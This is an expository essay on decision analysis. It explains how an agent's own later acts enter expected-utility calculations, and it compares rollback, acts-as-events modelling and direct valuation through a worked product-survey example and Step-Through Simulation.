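# Expected utility and one's own later acts: must every way of conditioning give the same answer?

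## What does it mean to count one's own later acts in a present choice?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. An option's outcome can depend on the weather, the market or other people, and also on what the agent does later. For example, a patient who agrees to a scan will afterwards accept or refuse an operation, and the scan may be pointless if she would refuse whatever it showed. The value of her *present choice*, the decision she can settle now, therefore depends partly on a *later act*, which she will choose afterwards and has not yet committed to.

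In expected utility theory, an agent picks the best of its available acts and averages over events it does not control, weighting them by probability. A later act could be treated either way, because the agent will control it when the time comes but may be quite unsure now what it will do. Decision analysis, which builds numerical models of real decisions for managers and officials, has one standard way of dealing with this and two less common ones.

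### A survey before a launch

We will use one example throughout. A firm has developed a product and may launch it. The product is good or bad, with probability 0.5 each. Launching pays 100 if the product is good and loses 80 if it is bad, while not launching pays 0. Before deciding, the firm may pay 5 for a market survey, which is correct with probability 0.8 whether the product is good or bad. The present choice is whether to buy the survey, and the launch is the later act.

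*Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. For the firm, utility equals money, so a gain of 10 counts the same whether the firm is rich or poor. The *expected utility* of an act is its average utility over the possible states of the world, calculated by multiplying the utility of the act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adding the results.

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

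Here a is the act and s runs over the states. Launching without a survey, for instance, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−80) = 10. Under the standard rule, the agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* restrict this version of the rule to cases where each state has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. The example meets this condition, since the firm cannot make its product good by launching it.

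The survey's 0.8 is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. It means that a good product will get a favourable verdict 80 per cent of the time. In general, the probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. Once a favourable verdict arrives, the firm needs the converse, the probability that the product is good given that verdict, which it can calculate using Bayes' theorem. The probability of a favourable verdict whether the product is good or bad is a *marginal* probability. It is the probability that the product is good and gets a favourable verdict, plus the probability that it is bad and gets one. Expected utilities can likewise be conditional, given that some further thing happens, or marginal, averaged over whether it happens.

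### The decision tree

A *decision tree* sets out a problem of this sort from left to right in the order in which things happen. Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977), in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, a manual for American defence staff, compare it to a road map that shows the possible destinations, what the traveller may meet on the way and what choices will come up later. A square marks a point where the decision maker chooses, and a circle marks a point where chance does. The firm's tree starts with a square for the survey. On the branch where the firm buys it, there follow a circle for the verdict, a square for the launch and, if the firm launches, a circle for the quality of the product. The other branch goes straight to the launch. Every path through the tree ends in one of six payoffs:

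| Survey | Launch | Product | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Good | 100 |
| No | Yes | Bad | −80 |
| No | No | Either | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Good | 95 |
| Yes | Yes | Bad | −85 |
| Yes | No | Either | −5 |

The verdict has no column because it changes none of the payoffs. Line by line, the survey just makes the firm 5 poorer. Any benefit must come through the launch decision, which the firm will make knowing the verdict. Kelly and Peterson (1975), in *Decision Theory Research*, a report on work for the American defence agencies, give the general principle that information is worth buying only if it changes behaviour, and that its value is the difference between the expected values of the new behaviour and the old. Valuing the survey therefore requires an assumption, explicit or tacit, about what the firm will do with it.

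### Savage's two proverbs

One way to make that assumption is to include every later act in the present choice. The American statistician Leonard Savage did this in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), which gave expected utility much of its modern foundation. He imagines a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. But if a rotten egg goes into the bowl, the cook must also decide what to have for breakfast, and the three acts don't cover that decision. Savage therefore replaces "break into bowl" with several acts, one of them "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". The series of decisions becomes a single choice of a policy, with an instruction for every contingency.

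Savage sums up this attitude in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He sees that the first proverb, taken to its limit, would have a person choose now one policy for the whole of life, down to the smallest detail. He calls that "utterly ridiculous" because the task is too large, and nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess in this way. He still keeps the principle, because he thinks that people who cross their bridges one at a time are applying it within a small world, which is a problem cut down until they can survey all of it. He leaves the choice of how to cut it down to judgement and experience, and admits that he cannot state criteria. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians have dropped the restriction to small worlds and treat the theory as the rational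 way to choose in all circumstances.

This restriction matters a good deal for later acts. Inside the small world, the firm has nothing to predict about its own acts, since the policy already contains the launch decision for each verdict. But present choices also lead to acts outside the small world. A firm that launches will later set prices, respond to competitors and perhaps withdraw the product. The tree shows none of these acts, yet the figures of 100 and −80 must already allow for them. Every estimate of utility therefore includes assumptions about some later acts, whether or not the analyst draws them in the tree.

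### Rollback and preposterior analysis

Listing whole policies is laborious even in a small world. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, took Savage's principles as given and worked out techniques for problems in which the decision maker can run an experiment before acting. They describe such a problem as a game of four moves against a fictitious player called chance. The decision maker chooses an experiment, chance chooses its result, the decision maker chooses a final act, and chance chooses the state of the world. They assign probabilities only to chance's moves, because they assume that the decision maker has full control over the other two.

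Their method, which decision analysts call *rollback* or backward induction, starts at the right-hand end of the tree. At each circle the analyst takes the expected utility of the branches. At each square the analyst keeps the best branch, strikes out the others and gives the square the value of the branch that remains. Step by step this leads back to the present choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer's own phrase for it is "averaging out and folding back". In symbols, with e for the experiment, z for its result, a for the final act and θ for the state of the world, the value of the whole problem is

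u\* = max over e of E [ max over a of E u(e, z, a, θ) ]

where the inner E averages over states given the result, and the outer E averages over results.

Raiffa and Schlaifer illustrate the procedure with a component for a complicated electronic system. The decision maker can adjust the component by hand, at extra expense, or install it as it is. An expensive and fallible test is also available. The probability that the component needs no adjustment is 0.7. The test comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the component needs no adjustment and 0.2 if it does, so the marginal probability of a favourable result is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. Given a favourable result, the probability that the component needs no adjustment rises to 0.49/0.55, or about 0.891.

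To fold back the tree, the analyst first finds the best act after each test result. After a favourable result, installing the component unadjusted has a utility of 94 if it is in order and 7 if it is not, for an expected utility of about 85. Adjusting it would give 68, so the analyst removes that branch. After an unfavourable result, the better act is to adjust, with a utility of 65. Testing is then worth 0.55 × 85 + 0.45 × 65 = 76. Without the test, adjusting gives 82 and not adjusting gives 81. The best course is therefore to adjust the component without testing it, even though the analyst would have acted differently depending on the test result. Information must change behaviour to be worth acquiring, but that may not be enough.

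The part of this work that concerns experiments not yet run is *preposterior analysis*. Raiffa and Schlaifer separate it from terminal analysis, in which the result is in hand and only the final act remains. In preposterior analysis the result is still unknown, so the analyst finds the best act after each result that might occur and averages the utilities of those acts. The calculation uses, in advance, the probabilities that the decision maker will hold only after the result. *Sequential Decisions* derives a well-known consequence for experiments that cost nothing. With d for the final act and X for the result,

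max over d of E U(d) ≤ E [ max over d of E( U(d) | X ) ]

The left side is the value of the best act the agent can choose without looking, and the right side is the average value of the best act after each result. The two sides are equal only if no result would lead the agent to a different act. All of the gain comes from the "max" inside the brackets on the right, which represents the assumption that the agent will later take the best act available, whatever the result.

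Raiffa and Schlaifer also solve the component problem in Savage's manner, by comparing complete strategies such as "test, and adjust only if the result is unfavourable". That strategy scores 76, while adjusting without a test scores 82 and is again the best choice. They prove that the two methods always recommend the same course, since the best overall strategy is the one that prescribes the best act after each result. The proof relies on an assumption that Siniscalchi (2010) states explicitly in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*. If an agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and its attitude to risk stays the same, then the course it judges best at a later point is also best from any earlier point. Economists call this *dynamic consistency*, and it justifies solving the end of the tree first.

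### Three ways to handle the launch

Back at the firm, rollback is one of three ways to bring the launch into the decision about the survey.

The shortest way is to average out the launch. The firm asks how good it would be to have the survey, all things considered, and draws no launch decision on that branch. The answer already averages over whatever the firm might do with the survey's verdict. The result is a utility *marginal* on later acts in the statistician's sense (not the economist's marginal utility, which is the value of one more unit of something).

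The firm can instead draw the launch as a circle. It then treats its own later act as an uncertain event and assigns it an *act probability*, the firm's probability that it will launch. It might think it would launch nine times in ten after a favourable verdict and three times in ten after an unfavourable one. This is the *acts-as-events model*, and it requires utilities conditional on each later act. These utilities need some care because the act can be evidence about the product. If the firm supposes only that it has bought the survey and then launched, the verdict was probably favourable, and the product is more likely to be good than it was before.

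In rollback, we draw a square after each verdict, work out whether launching or holding back has the higher expected utility there, and treat the firm as certain to do whichever is better. The firm needs no opinion about its own habits.

One method therefore requires an overall judgement, another a forecast of oneself, and the third a calculation of what would be best. Suppose that the directors have grown fond of the product and will probably launch it whatever the survey finds. Under rollback, the survey would have the value it has for a firm that follows it, while an honest forecast of the directors' behaviour would put the value lower. Yet Brown (1978) claimed in *Heresy in Decision Analysis* that all three methods give the same expected utility if the analyst conditions properly. If the firm gets three different figures for the same survey, has it made a mistake, or can each figure be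 right?

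## Why must every way of conditioning on later acts give the same expected utility?

In *Heresy in Decision Analysis*, Brown wrote that nothing in logic requires an analyst to treat one later act as certain, as preposterior analysis does. He was criticising a common practice in his own field. He worked for Decisions and Designs, a Virginia consultancy that analysed decisions for the American defence agencies, and he co-wrote Barclay and colleagues' handbook, which taught officials to fold back decision trees.

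In *Research on Decision-Analytic Technology*, his final report to the Office of Naval Research, Brown (1978) claimed that a *coherent* person gets the same expected utility whichever events he conditions on, provided that he conditions properly. A coherent person's judgements obey the laws of probability and fit together.

People often fall short of this. Brown observes in the same report that different models of a problem can lead to very different conclusions even when one person supplies all the inputs. So he did not expect the methods always to agree in practice. But if his claim is right, a disagreement means that somebody has made a mistake.

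The claim was also useful in practice, because if every correct way of conditioning gives the same answer, an analyst can stop drawing the tree wherever the remaining judgements are easiest to make. Kelly and Peterson had already tried treating later acts as events in a May 1974 progress report on military intelligence, written with Brown and Scott Barclay. Their trees were too large to fill in. A tree with five two-way forks in a row has 32 paths and one with ten has 1,024, and it can be almost impossible to list every decision that a piece of intelligence might affect.

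### The identity

Let a be the present option, b the later act, s the state of the world and u(a, b, s) the utility of the outcome. The expected utility of a is an average over everything that might follow, including what the agent does:

U(a) = Σ over b and s of P(b, s | a) × u(a, b, s)

P(b, s | a) is the probability, given a, that the agent will do b and that the state is s. By the definition of conditional probability, it equals P(b | a) × P(s | a, b). If we substitute this product and collect the terms for each later act, we get

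U(a) = Σ over b of P(b | a) × [ Σ over s of P(s | a, b) × u(a, b, s) ]

The expression in square brackets is the utility of a *conditional on the later act* b. If we write it as U(a, b), the result is

U(a) = Σ over b of P(b | a) × U(a, b)

Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. A school can work out its average mark from all the pupils at once, or take the average of each class and weight it by the number of pupils in that class. Both methods give the same answer as long as every pupil belongs to exactly one class. Likewise, the later acts must cover every possibility without overlapping. An act with probability zero gets no weight, so nobody needs to work out what would follow from it.

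The proof doesn't depend on b being an act, and the algebra would be the same if b were tomorrow's weather. The identity also holds for an agent who expects to choose b foolishly. Barclay and colleagues define an event as something partly or completely outside the decision maker's direct control, although earlier acts may affect its chances. A later act fits that definition at the time of the present choice. The firm cannot settle today whether it will launch, but it can change the probability of launching by ordering a survey.

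The proof requires *consistent conditioning*, which means using the same probabilities and utilities throughout the calculation and conditioning each utility on exactly the events that its weight refers to. The weight P(b | a) is the probability of b given a, so the utility it multiplies must also assume both a and b, along with whatever they reveal about the state of the world. The algebra does not depend on whether such probabilities should guide choice when an act indicates something it does not cause. That question is disputed, and Richard Jeffrey, who based his theory of preference on conditional expected utility, discusses these cases in *Decision*.

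### The survey, calculated four ways

We can now value the firm's survey. The two verdicts are equally likely. After a favourable one the product is good with probability 0.8, so launching is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−80) = 64. After an unfavourable one the probability falls to 0.2, and launching is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−80) = −44. Holding back is worth 0 in both cases. Rollback therefore has the firm launch after a favourable verdict and hold back after an unfavourable one. With the cost of the survey taken off, the survey branch is worth

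0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 27

Launching at once is worth 10, so the firm should buy the survey.

Now let us treat the launch as an event and leave the verdict out of the tree. A firm that follows the survey will launch with probability 0.5. If it has bought the survey and launched, then the verdict was favourable, and its expected utility is 64 − 5 = 59. If it has held back, it has lost the 5 it paid for the survey. The identity gives

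0.5 × 59 + 0.5 × (−5) = 27

Kelly and Peterson also describe a model without later acts, in which the analyst assigns probabilities directly to the final outcomes. The survey branch can end in a successful launch with payoff 95 and probability 0.4, a failed launch with payoff −85 and probability 0.1, or no launch with payoff −5 and probability 0.5. The utility marginal on later acts is the average, 38 − 8.5 − 2.5, which is again 27. An experienced director might estimate it without these steps.

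Brown's claim covers any selection of events, so we should get the same answer if we condition on the quality of the product. If the product is good, the survey result will be favorable with probability 0.8, and the branch is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × (−5) = 75. If it is bad, the branch is worth 0.2 × (−85) + 0.8 × (−5) = −21. The two branches are equally likely, so the expected utility is the average of 75 and −21, which is 27.

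### Rollback as a special case

To see where rollback fits in, we need to put the information that arrives before the later act back into the formula. Let z be that information, which for the firm is the verdict. Applying the identity twice gives

U(a) = Σ over z of P(z | a) × Σ over b of P(b | a, z) × U(a, z, b)

Here P(b | a, z) is the act probability once the information has arrived, and U(a, z, b) is the expected utility given the option, the information and the later act. Rollback replaces the whole inner sum with the largest U(a, z, b). If one act is better than all the others, this is correct only when the agent is certain to choose it, so that its probability is 1 and every other act has probability 0. (If two acts tie for best, it makes no difference how the agent divides its probability between them.)

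Brown describes preposterior analysis as a special case of the acts-as-events model, in which the analyst has modelled enough of the information to imply that each later act has a probability of zero or one. The same person may be unsure today whether he will launch but certain what he would do after a given verdict.

Even when every later act has a probability of zero or one, rollback can give the wrong value. The directors who have grown fond of the product will launch it after either verdict, though launching is the wrong act after an unfavourable one. For them the survey branch is worth 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × (−44) − 5 = 5, but rollback still values it at 27. Rollback therefore assumes both that the information in the tree settles what the agent will do and that the agent will do what is best. Kelly and Peterson include both assumptions when they describe rollback as treating the act with the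 highest conditional expected utility as certain. They call rollback's assumptions strong and rarely met, and object mainly to the assumption that the tree contains enough of the information.

This can fail even if the agent always chooses the best act. Suppose that the trade press will review the product before the launch, and that the reviews, like the survey, are right with probability 0.8. The analyst has left them out of the tree. If a good review follows an unfavourable verdict, the two cancel out, so the product is again good with probability 0.5 and launching is worth 10. The probability of a good review after an unfavourable verdict is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. So in a tree without the reviews, a perfectly rational firm launches after an unfavourable verdict with probability 0.32.

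The utility multiplied by that 0.32 has to change as well. A launch after an unfavourable verdict now shows that the review was good, so it is worth 10 before the cost of the survey, not −44. Given an unfavourable verdict, the firm can expect 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 from its later choice. An analyst who kept −44 would get about −14 and conclude that the firm loses money by responding sensibly to the reviews.

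Economists still usually have an agent maximise expected utility within a model they take to be complete and correct, as Hammond notes in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees* (2024). Barclay and colleagues thought that such a model was possible in theory for any decision, but expected most actual models to be partial. Rollback can work in a partial model, as long as the model includes whatever will determine the later act.

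Kelly and Peterson's work on intelligence spending, which considered the threat of a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile, shows what an analyst can do when that condition fails. Intelligence specialists at a workshop estimated a 15 per cent chance of a major Soviet effort, an 80 per cent chance that it would succeed, and an 85 per cent chance that American intelligence would detect the missile and convince the decision makers. Even then, officials might do little for political or budgetary reasons. The clients had no control over much of this, so Kelly and Peterson assigned probabilities to the officials' responses and did not assume that they would choose the best one. On these partly illustrative figures, the expected cost of the missile to the United States was about $160 million over four or five years. Without one of the intelligence sources it was about $200 million, so that source was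 worth about $40 million. These later acts were other people's, and assigning probabilities to other people's acts is less controversial than assigning them to one's own.

### The uninformed launch

The acts-as-events model has a trap of its own. An analyst who treats the launch as an event needs to know what the survey branch is worth if the firm launches. There is already a figure for launching, the 10 that the firm would expect if it launched at once. It is tempting to take off 5 for the survey and use the result:

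0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0

On this calculation the survey is worth less than launching at once, so the firm turns it down and, by the correct calculation, gives up 17.

The analyst has multiplied 0.5, the probability of a launch by a firm that has bought the survey and will follow it, by 10, the value of a launch by a firm that has no survey. In the school example, this would be multiplying the number of pupils in one class by the average mark of the whole school. The mistake is easy to make because "launch the product" describes both acts equally well.

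How strongly a launch indicates a good product depends on how closely the firm follows the survey. We can compare three firms, assuming that each has no information about the product except the verdict:

| | Follows the survey | Usually follows it | Always launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of launching after a favourable verdict | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability of launching after an unfavourable verdict | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
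| Probability that the product is good, given a launch | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the survey branch, given a launch | 59 | 32 | 5 |
| Utility of the survey branch | 27 | 17.2 | 5 |
| The same, with the uninformed figure for launching | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The middle column uses the act probabilities suggested earlier. This firm launches with probability 0.6, and three quarters of its launches follow a favourable verdict, so the product is good in 65 per cent of them. The branch is worth 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × (−5) = 17.2. We get the same figure if we draw the verdict first and then average over whether the firm launches after each one.

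For the firm that always launches, the uninformed figure is correct, because its launch is no evidence about the verdict. For the other two it is too low. In this example the error is 27 times the gap between the probability of launching after a favourable verdict and the probability after an unfavourable one. (This is the covariance between launching and the value of launching, given the verdict.) The better a firm uses information, the more this mistake makes it undervalue information. Kelly and Peterson had complained that the usual assumption of predictable later acts typically undervalues the search for information, but their alternative can also undervalue it if applied carelessly.

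### Two prices for the same thing

The identity shows that a coherent agent will get the same figure by every method, but not why an agent should be coherent. Suppose the firm, when asked directly, values the survey branch at 20, while its act probabilities and conditional utilities imply 27. A traditional argument against holding both views is that a trader who knew nothing about the product could take money from the firm without risk.

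Assume that the firm's utility is linear in money and that it will buy or sell anything at the price it considers fair. It has ordered the survey and is waiting for the verdict. Let X be the amount that the branch will finally pay, which is 95, −85 or −5. The trader offers five transactions together. The table shows what the firm receives from each, with a minus sign for what it gives up:

| Transaction | Now | If the firm launches | If it holds back |
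|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sells X for 20 | 20 | −X | −X |
| It buys a bet that pays 59 if it launches | −29.5 | 59 | 0 |
| It sells a bet that pays 5 if it holds back | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| It agrees to buy X for 59 if it launches | 0 | X − 59 | 0 |
| It agrees to take X back, with a payment of 5, if it holds back | 0 | 0 | X + 5 |
| Total | −7 | 0 | 0 |

By its own figures, the firm should find each of these fair. It thinks X is worth 20, so it will sell at that price. It thinks it will launch with probability 0.5, so a fair price is 29.5 for the bet on launching and 2.5 for the bet on holding back. It values X at 59 if it launches. If it holds back, X is a debt of 5, which the firm will take on in return for 5.

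After all five transactions, the firm owns X again but has lost 7, because it sold X for 20 and bought it back in pieces for 27. It loses 7 whatever the verdict, whatever it does and whether or not the product is any good. If its direct figure had been higher than 27, the trader could have run the transactions in the opposite direction.

The argument works only if utility is linear in money. A firm that feared large losses might reasonably sell X for 20 and refuse to buy it back in pieces for 27, since the price it would accept for each piece would depend on what else it held. The identity doesn't require this assumption, because it averages utilities, however they relate to money. The firm must also hold all its prices at the same time, since a firm that said 20 last month and says 27 today may have learned something in between.

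Two of the transactions are bets on the firm's own act, and some philosophers deny that an agent can sensibly make such bets. One difficulty here is that the bet on launching, taken alone, would change the probability used to set its price. If the firm kept its business and accepted only that bet, it would launch even after an unfavourable verdict, because the 59 from the bet would outweigh the expected loss of 44. The trader therefore has to offer all five transactions together. The firm's final position is then X minus 7 whatever it does, so it has the same reasons for and against launching as it had before.

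Few firms will meet a trader like this, and those that do could refuse to deal, but conflicting figures can still harm them. Suppose a competitor offers 23 for the rights to the product before the firm has ordered the survey. The firm should accept if the survey branch is worth 20 and refuse if it is worth 27. Its decision would then depend on whether the analyst asked for one overall figure or for the parts, a choice that has nothing to do with the product or the offer.

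Itzhak Gilboa's account of irrationality, which Hammond quotes, gives a reason to object to this without appealing to betting. For Gilboa, behaviour is irrational for a person if, after seeing an analysis of her choices, she would want to change them or choose differently in future. Most directors would presumably want to change their figures if they saw they had put two prices on the same branch. But this standard is weaker than a law of reason, because Gilboa allows that people differ in how much they care about the axioms of decision theory, just as they differ in how much they value wealth. By his definition, a director who saw the conflict and did not mind it would not be irrational.

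### Which figure should change?

Once the firm notices that it holds both 20 and 27, it must change something to satisfy the identity, but the identity doesn't determine what. The firm could raise the direct figure to 27, or keep the 20 and revise its act probabilities, its view of the survey's accuracy or its estimates of the payoffs. Brown saw this as a gap in the theory. He wrote that formal models force a person's judgements into agreement, but that there are in general any number of ways to adjust them, and decision theory had no rule for choosing one.

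With the statistician Dennis Lindley and the psychologist Amos Tversky, he developed an approach to this problem for cases where a person's probabilities conflict. It treats the person's answers as readings from an instrument that is not perfectly precise. In one version, the analyst uses least squares to estimate the person's "true" probabilities from the answers. In another, an outside observer has coherent probabilities of his own and revises them based on the answers.

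To apply the least-squares idea to the survey, suppose the firm thinks its calculated figure could easily be wrong by 2 and its direct figure by 4, and that the two errors are unrelated. The calculated figure should then get four times the weight of the direct one, and the compromise is (4 × 27 + 20) / 5 = 25.6. The firm would still have to adjust the parts until they also gave 25.6, because otherwise they would still give 27 and conflict with the compromise.

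A compromise is sometimes wrong, because the direct figure may reflect information that the calculation leaves out. The survey branch is worth 20 to a firm that always launches after a favourable verdict, launches about 32 per cent of the time after an unfavourable one, and knows nothing about the product except the verdict. A director who said 20 may have known roughly how his colleagues respond to bad news. If so, the 27 is wrong, because it assumes that they will follow the survey.

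So the firm can get different figures for the survey without making an arithmetic error, if it uses a different forecast of its later behaviour for each one. But it cannot coherently hold all those forecasts at once. The identity gives 27 for a firm that follows the survey, 17.2 for one that usually follows it and 5 for one that always launches. Launching at once is worth 10, so only the first two firms should buy the survey. To decide whether to buy it, the directors need to know how they will act when the verdict arrives.

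## How can utility be assessed when later acts are left open?

A decision analyst gets most of the numbers in a model by interviewing people. To value the survey, the analyst might ask one of the firm's directors a series of questions and turn his answers into probabilities and utilities. If the director is coherent, the expected utility is the same however the analyst divides the branch, so the analyst can look for questions the director can answer. One broad question takes little time but may get a poor answer. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but there can be far too many of them.

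Ulvila, Brown and Randall (1976), in *Step-Through Simulation*, compare several kinds of model on this basis. The table applies three of them to the survey branch and adds the acts-as-events model:

| Method | A question for the director | Figures needed | What he must allow for unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct value | How good would it be to have the survey? | 1 | The verdict, the launch decision and the quality of the product |
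| Direct probabilities | How likely are a successful launch, a failed launch and no launch? | 5 | The verdict and the launch decision |
| Acts as events | How likely are we to launch, and how good would that be? | 3 | The verdict, and what a launch would reveal about the product |
| Full tree | How likely is a favourable verdict, and how likely is the product to be good after it? | 6 | Only what the tree omits |

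The counts include probabilities and payoffs but leave out any probability that follows from the others.

With direct valuation, the decision maker rates each present option, either as a whole or under several headings such as profit and reputation. If there are several headings, the analyst then weights and adds the ratings. Uncertainty and later acts affect the result only through the ratings. Ulvila and colleagues think this works well for fairly simple decisions that depend on trade-offs between the headings. In a complex decision, one rating has to cover everything that might follow the option, and they warn that this rating can be grossly inaccurate.

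The ratings can come from a direct question or from choices between gambles. In the textbook method, the director compares getting an outcome for sure with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and names the chance of the best outcome that would make him indifferent between the two. That chance is the utility of the sure outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Kelly and Peterson reported that this method looked less promising in practice than asking people to rate the outcomes.

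With direct probabilities, the director says how likely each main outcome is and how good it would be. For a quantity with many possible values, such as profit, the analyst can avoid asking for probabilities by asking for a profit that the firm is as likely to exceed as to miss. The director then splits the ranges above and below that figure in the same way. Kelly and Peterson based this approach on research suggesting that people find it easier to say when two quantities are equal than to judge how much larger one is. Ulvila and colleagues recommend direct probabilities for simple decisions in which uncertainty matters more than trade-offs.

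Individual judgements are least demanding in the full tree, but a large tree can require millions of them. The analyst can shorten the tree by stopping earlier, but the final outcomes are then harder to value. Kelly and Peterson noticed this pattern across a range of problems in defence, foreign policy and business. Models that covered a short period had simple probabilities and complicated scales of value, and models that covered a long period had the reverse. If the firm's tree stops at the launch, the director must value having launched while all the pricing decisions and competitors' moves are still to come. If it runs to the end of the product's life, he can value the outcomes by adding up the profits, but he needs probabilities for everything that happens on the way.

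### Asking about a later act

In the acts-as-events model, the analyst first estimates the probability of each later act given a present option, asking, for example, "If we buy the survey, how likely are we to launch?" The analyst then assesses utility by asking, "Suppose we have bought the survey and then launched. How good would our position be?" and asks the same about holding back. After repeating both steps for every other present option, the analyst uses the identity to combine the answers.

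The question about utility is harder than it sounds, because the director has to allow for whatever would have led the firm to launch. He will probably answer it better if the analyst first asks him why the firm might have launched.

Suppose the firm that usually follows the survey buys a survey for each of 100 products like this one. Fifty get a favourable verdict, and the firm launches 45 of them, of which 36 are good. The other 50 get an unfavourable verdict, and the firm launches 15 of them, of which 3 are good. So 39 of the 60 launched products are good, or 65 per cent, as calculated earlier.

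If the director has to go through every verdict to answer, leaving the verdict out of the tree saves the analyst no work. The acts-as-events model is more useful when the director can judge the result of a launch directly. A firm that has surveyed and launched many similar products can look up how many succeeded, and that proportion already reflects whatever led the firm to launch them. But the proportion applies to the next product only if the firm still decides on launches the same way.

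### Step-Through Simulation

Some problems are too complicated for broad questions and too large for a full tree. Cameron Peterson suggested a way of dealing with them while he was directing a project on decision aids for the commanders of naval task forces, and Ulvila and colleagues developed it into Step-Through Simulation. It is a variant of Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer follows many random paths through a tree, picking each branch with its assigned probability, and averages the values at the ends. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation saves calculation, but the analyst still has to fill in the whole tree beforehand. In Step-Through, the decision maker supplies each part of the tree only when a path reaches it:

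1. The decision maker picks one of the present options.
2. He describes what comes next, which may be an event or a later act of his own.
3. If it is an event, he lists the possible results with their probabilities, and a random draw selects one.
4. If it is a later act, he chooses what to do.
5. He and the analyst repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach an outcome, and he gives it a value.
6. They follow more paths from the same option, which gives a sample of values.
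7. They do the same for every other option and compare the samples.

Unlikely parts of the tree may never come up, and then nobody has to describe them.

Step 4 has two alternatives. The decision maker can choose a strategy before the simulation starts, such as launching only after a favourable verdict, and follow it on every path. Or he can treat his own act as an event, give it a probability and let the random draw determine what he does.

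These treatments can give different answers for the firm. With a preset strategy, the average estimates the survey's value to a firm that keeps to that strategy. If the director chooses on the spot, he doesn't need to forecast his own behaviour or calculate the best act. As long as he chooses as he would in reality, the average estimates the survey's value to him, given all his habits.

But the director can respond only to what has happened on the simulated path. Suppose again that the trade press will review the product, but that nobody has thought to include the reviews in the simulation. A rational director would hold back after every unfavourable verdict in the simulation, although in reality he would launch after 32 per cent of them. Treating the launch after an unfavourable verdict as an event with probability 0.32 corrects for the missing reviews, as long as the later probabilities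 take account of what can be inferred from the launch.

### A strike at sea

Ulvila and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented crisis. An American task force is supporting one minor power, Orange, against another, Purple, which is backed by a major power, Black. The commander has orders to begin air strikes on Purple at hour 40. He could also hit three bomber bases at hour 36. This would reduce the threat from the air, but it would sacrifice surprise and might provoke an earlier response. His three options are no early strike, an early strike with his normal defences, and an early strike with increased defences.

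Many later acts might follow, including rescue operations and attacks on Black's missile ships. The full tree has over a million paths, and the report does not try to fill it in. It does assign values to the possible outcomes, described by whether American and Black forces fight, how much damage each side suffers and how far the mission succeeds. Complete success without a fight scores 100. A fight that leaves the American force heavily damaged and the mission aborted scores 0.

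The first path begins with no early strike. The commander gives probabilities for the enemy's possible reactions, and in the draw Purple attacks the American picket ships. He then gives probabilities for the damage, and this time the draw is two destroyers damaged but still operating. Next he himself chooses neither to replace the ships nor to attack Purple. The path eventually ends in the worst outcome, which has a value of 0.

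A single path gives little information about an option, so the example also shows possible results from samples of 20 paths per option. These figures are invented too. With no early strike, the values have a mean of 27 and a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 24. An early strike with increased defences has a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 30. An early strike with normal defences has the lowest mean of the three and the largest standard deviation, 35. Ulvila and colleagues suggest that the early strike with increased defences might be best, because its mean is much higher than that of no early strike and its standard deviation is only slightly higher.

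If these values are utilities, the scatter should not count against an option, because utility already includes the commander's attitude to risk, but it does affect how far he can trust the means. The typical error of a sample mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of paths. This is about 5.4 for no early strike and 6.7 for the early strike with increased defences, so the typical error of the difference between the two means is about 8.6. The actual difference is 21, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

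The error depends on the number of paths and on how much their final values vary. Ulvila and colleagues stress that it doesn't depend on the length of the paths. The decision maker can therefore add detail to the model without running more trials, though he has to answer more questions on each one.

Options that are closer in value need many more paths. For the firm that follows the survey, the payoffs have a standard deviation of about 60 with the survey and 90 if it launches at once. With 20 paths for each option, the typical error of the difference between the means is about 24, while the true difference is 17, so the firm would rank the two options wrongly roughly one time in four. Reducing the typical error to half the true difference would take about 160 paths for each option, which is far more work than solving a tree with six figures directly. Step-Through is better suited to large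 trees in which the options differ a good deal.

Even then, a small sample can miss a rare disaster. An event with a probability of 0.02 on each path will be missing from about two in three samples of 20 paths. *Decision Structuring Aid* (Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues, 1977), from the same naval research programme, takes another approach to this problem. The procedure starts with a small tree, and a computer works out where further detail would be most likely to change the decision. It then prompts the commander to consider, for example, whether anything could cause him to lose more aircraft in an air strike. If he thinks of something, the program tests whether it could affect the decision before adding it to the tree. An unlikely event can therefore get attention if its consequences are serious enough. Merkhofer and colleagues reported satisfactory models from their early, informal experiments,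 but thought the procedure needed more work before anyone could judge its value.

### The workshop trials

Ulvila and colleagues tested Step-Through in five informal workshop trials. The problems included military decisions like the one above and personal career decisions. The subjects were trained decision analysts and military officers, some of whom had encountered decision analysis before.

The trials differed in how much of the problem the subject had modelled beforehand. This ranged from nothing to the whole sequence of acts and events, which uncertainties depended on which others, and the values of the outcomes. In between, the subject had set out the most likely path for each option, the criteria of value and the values of the outcomes.

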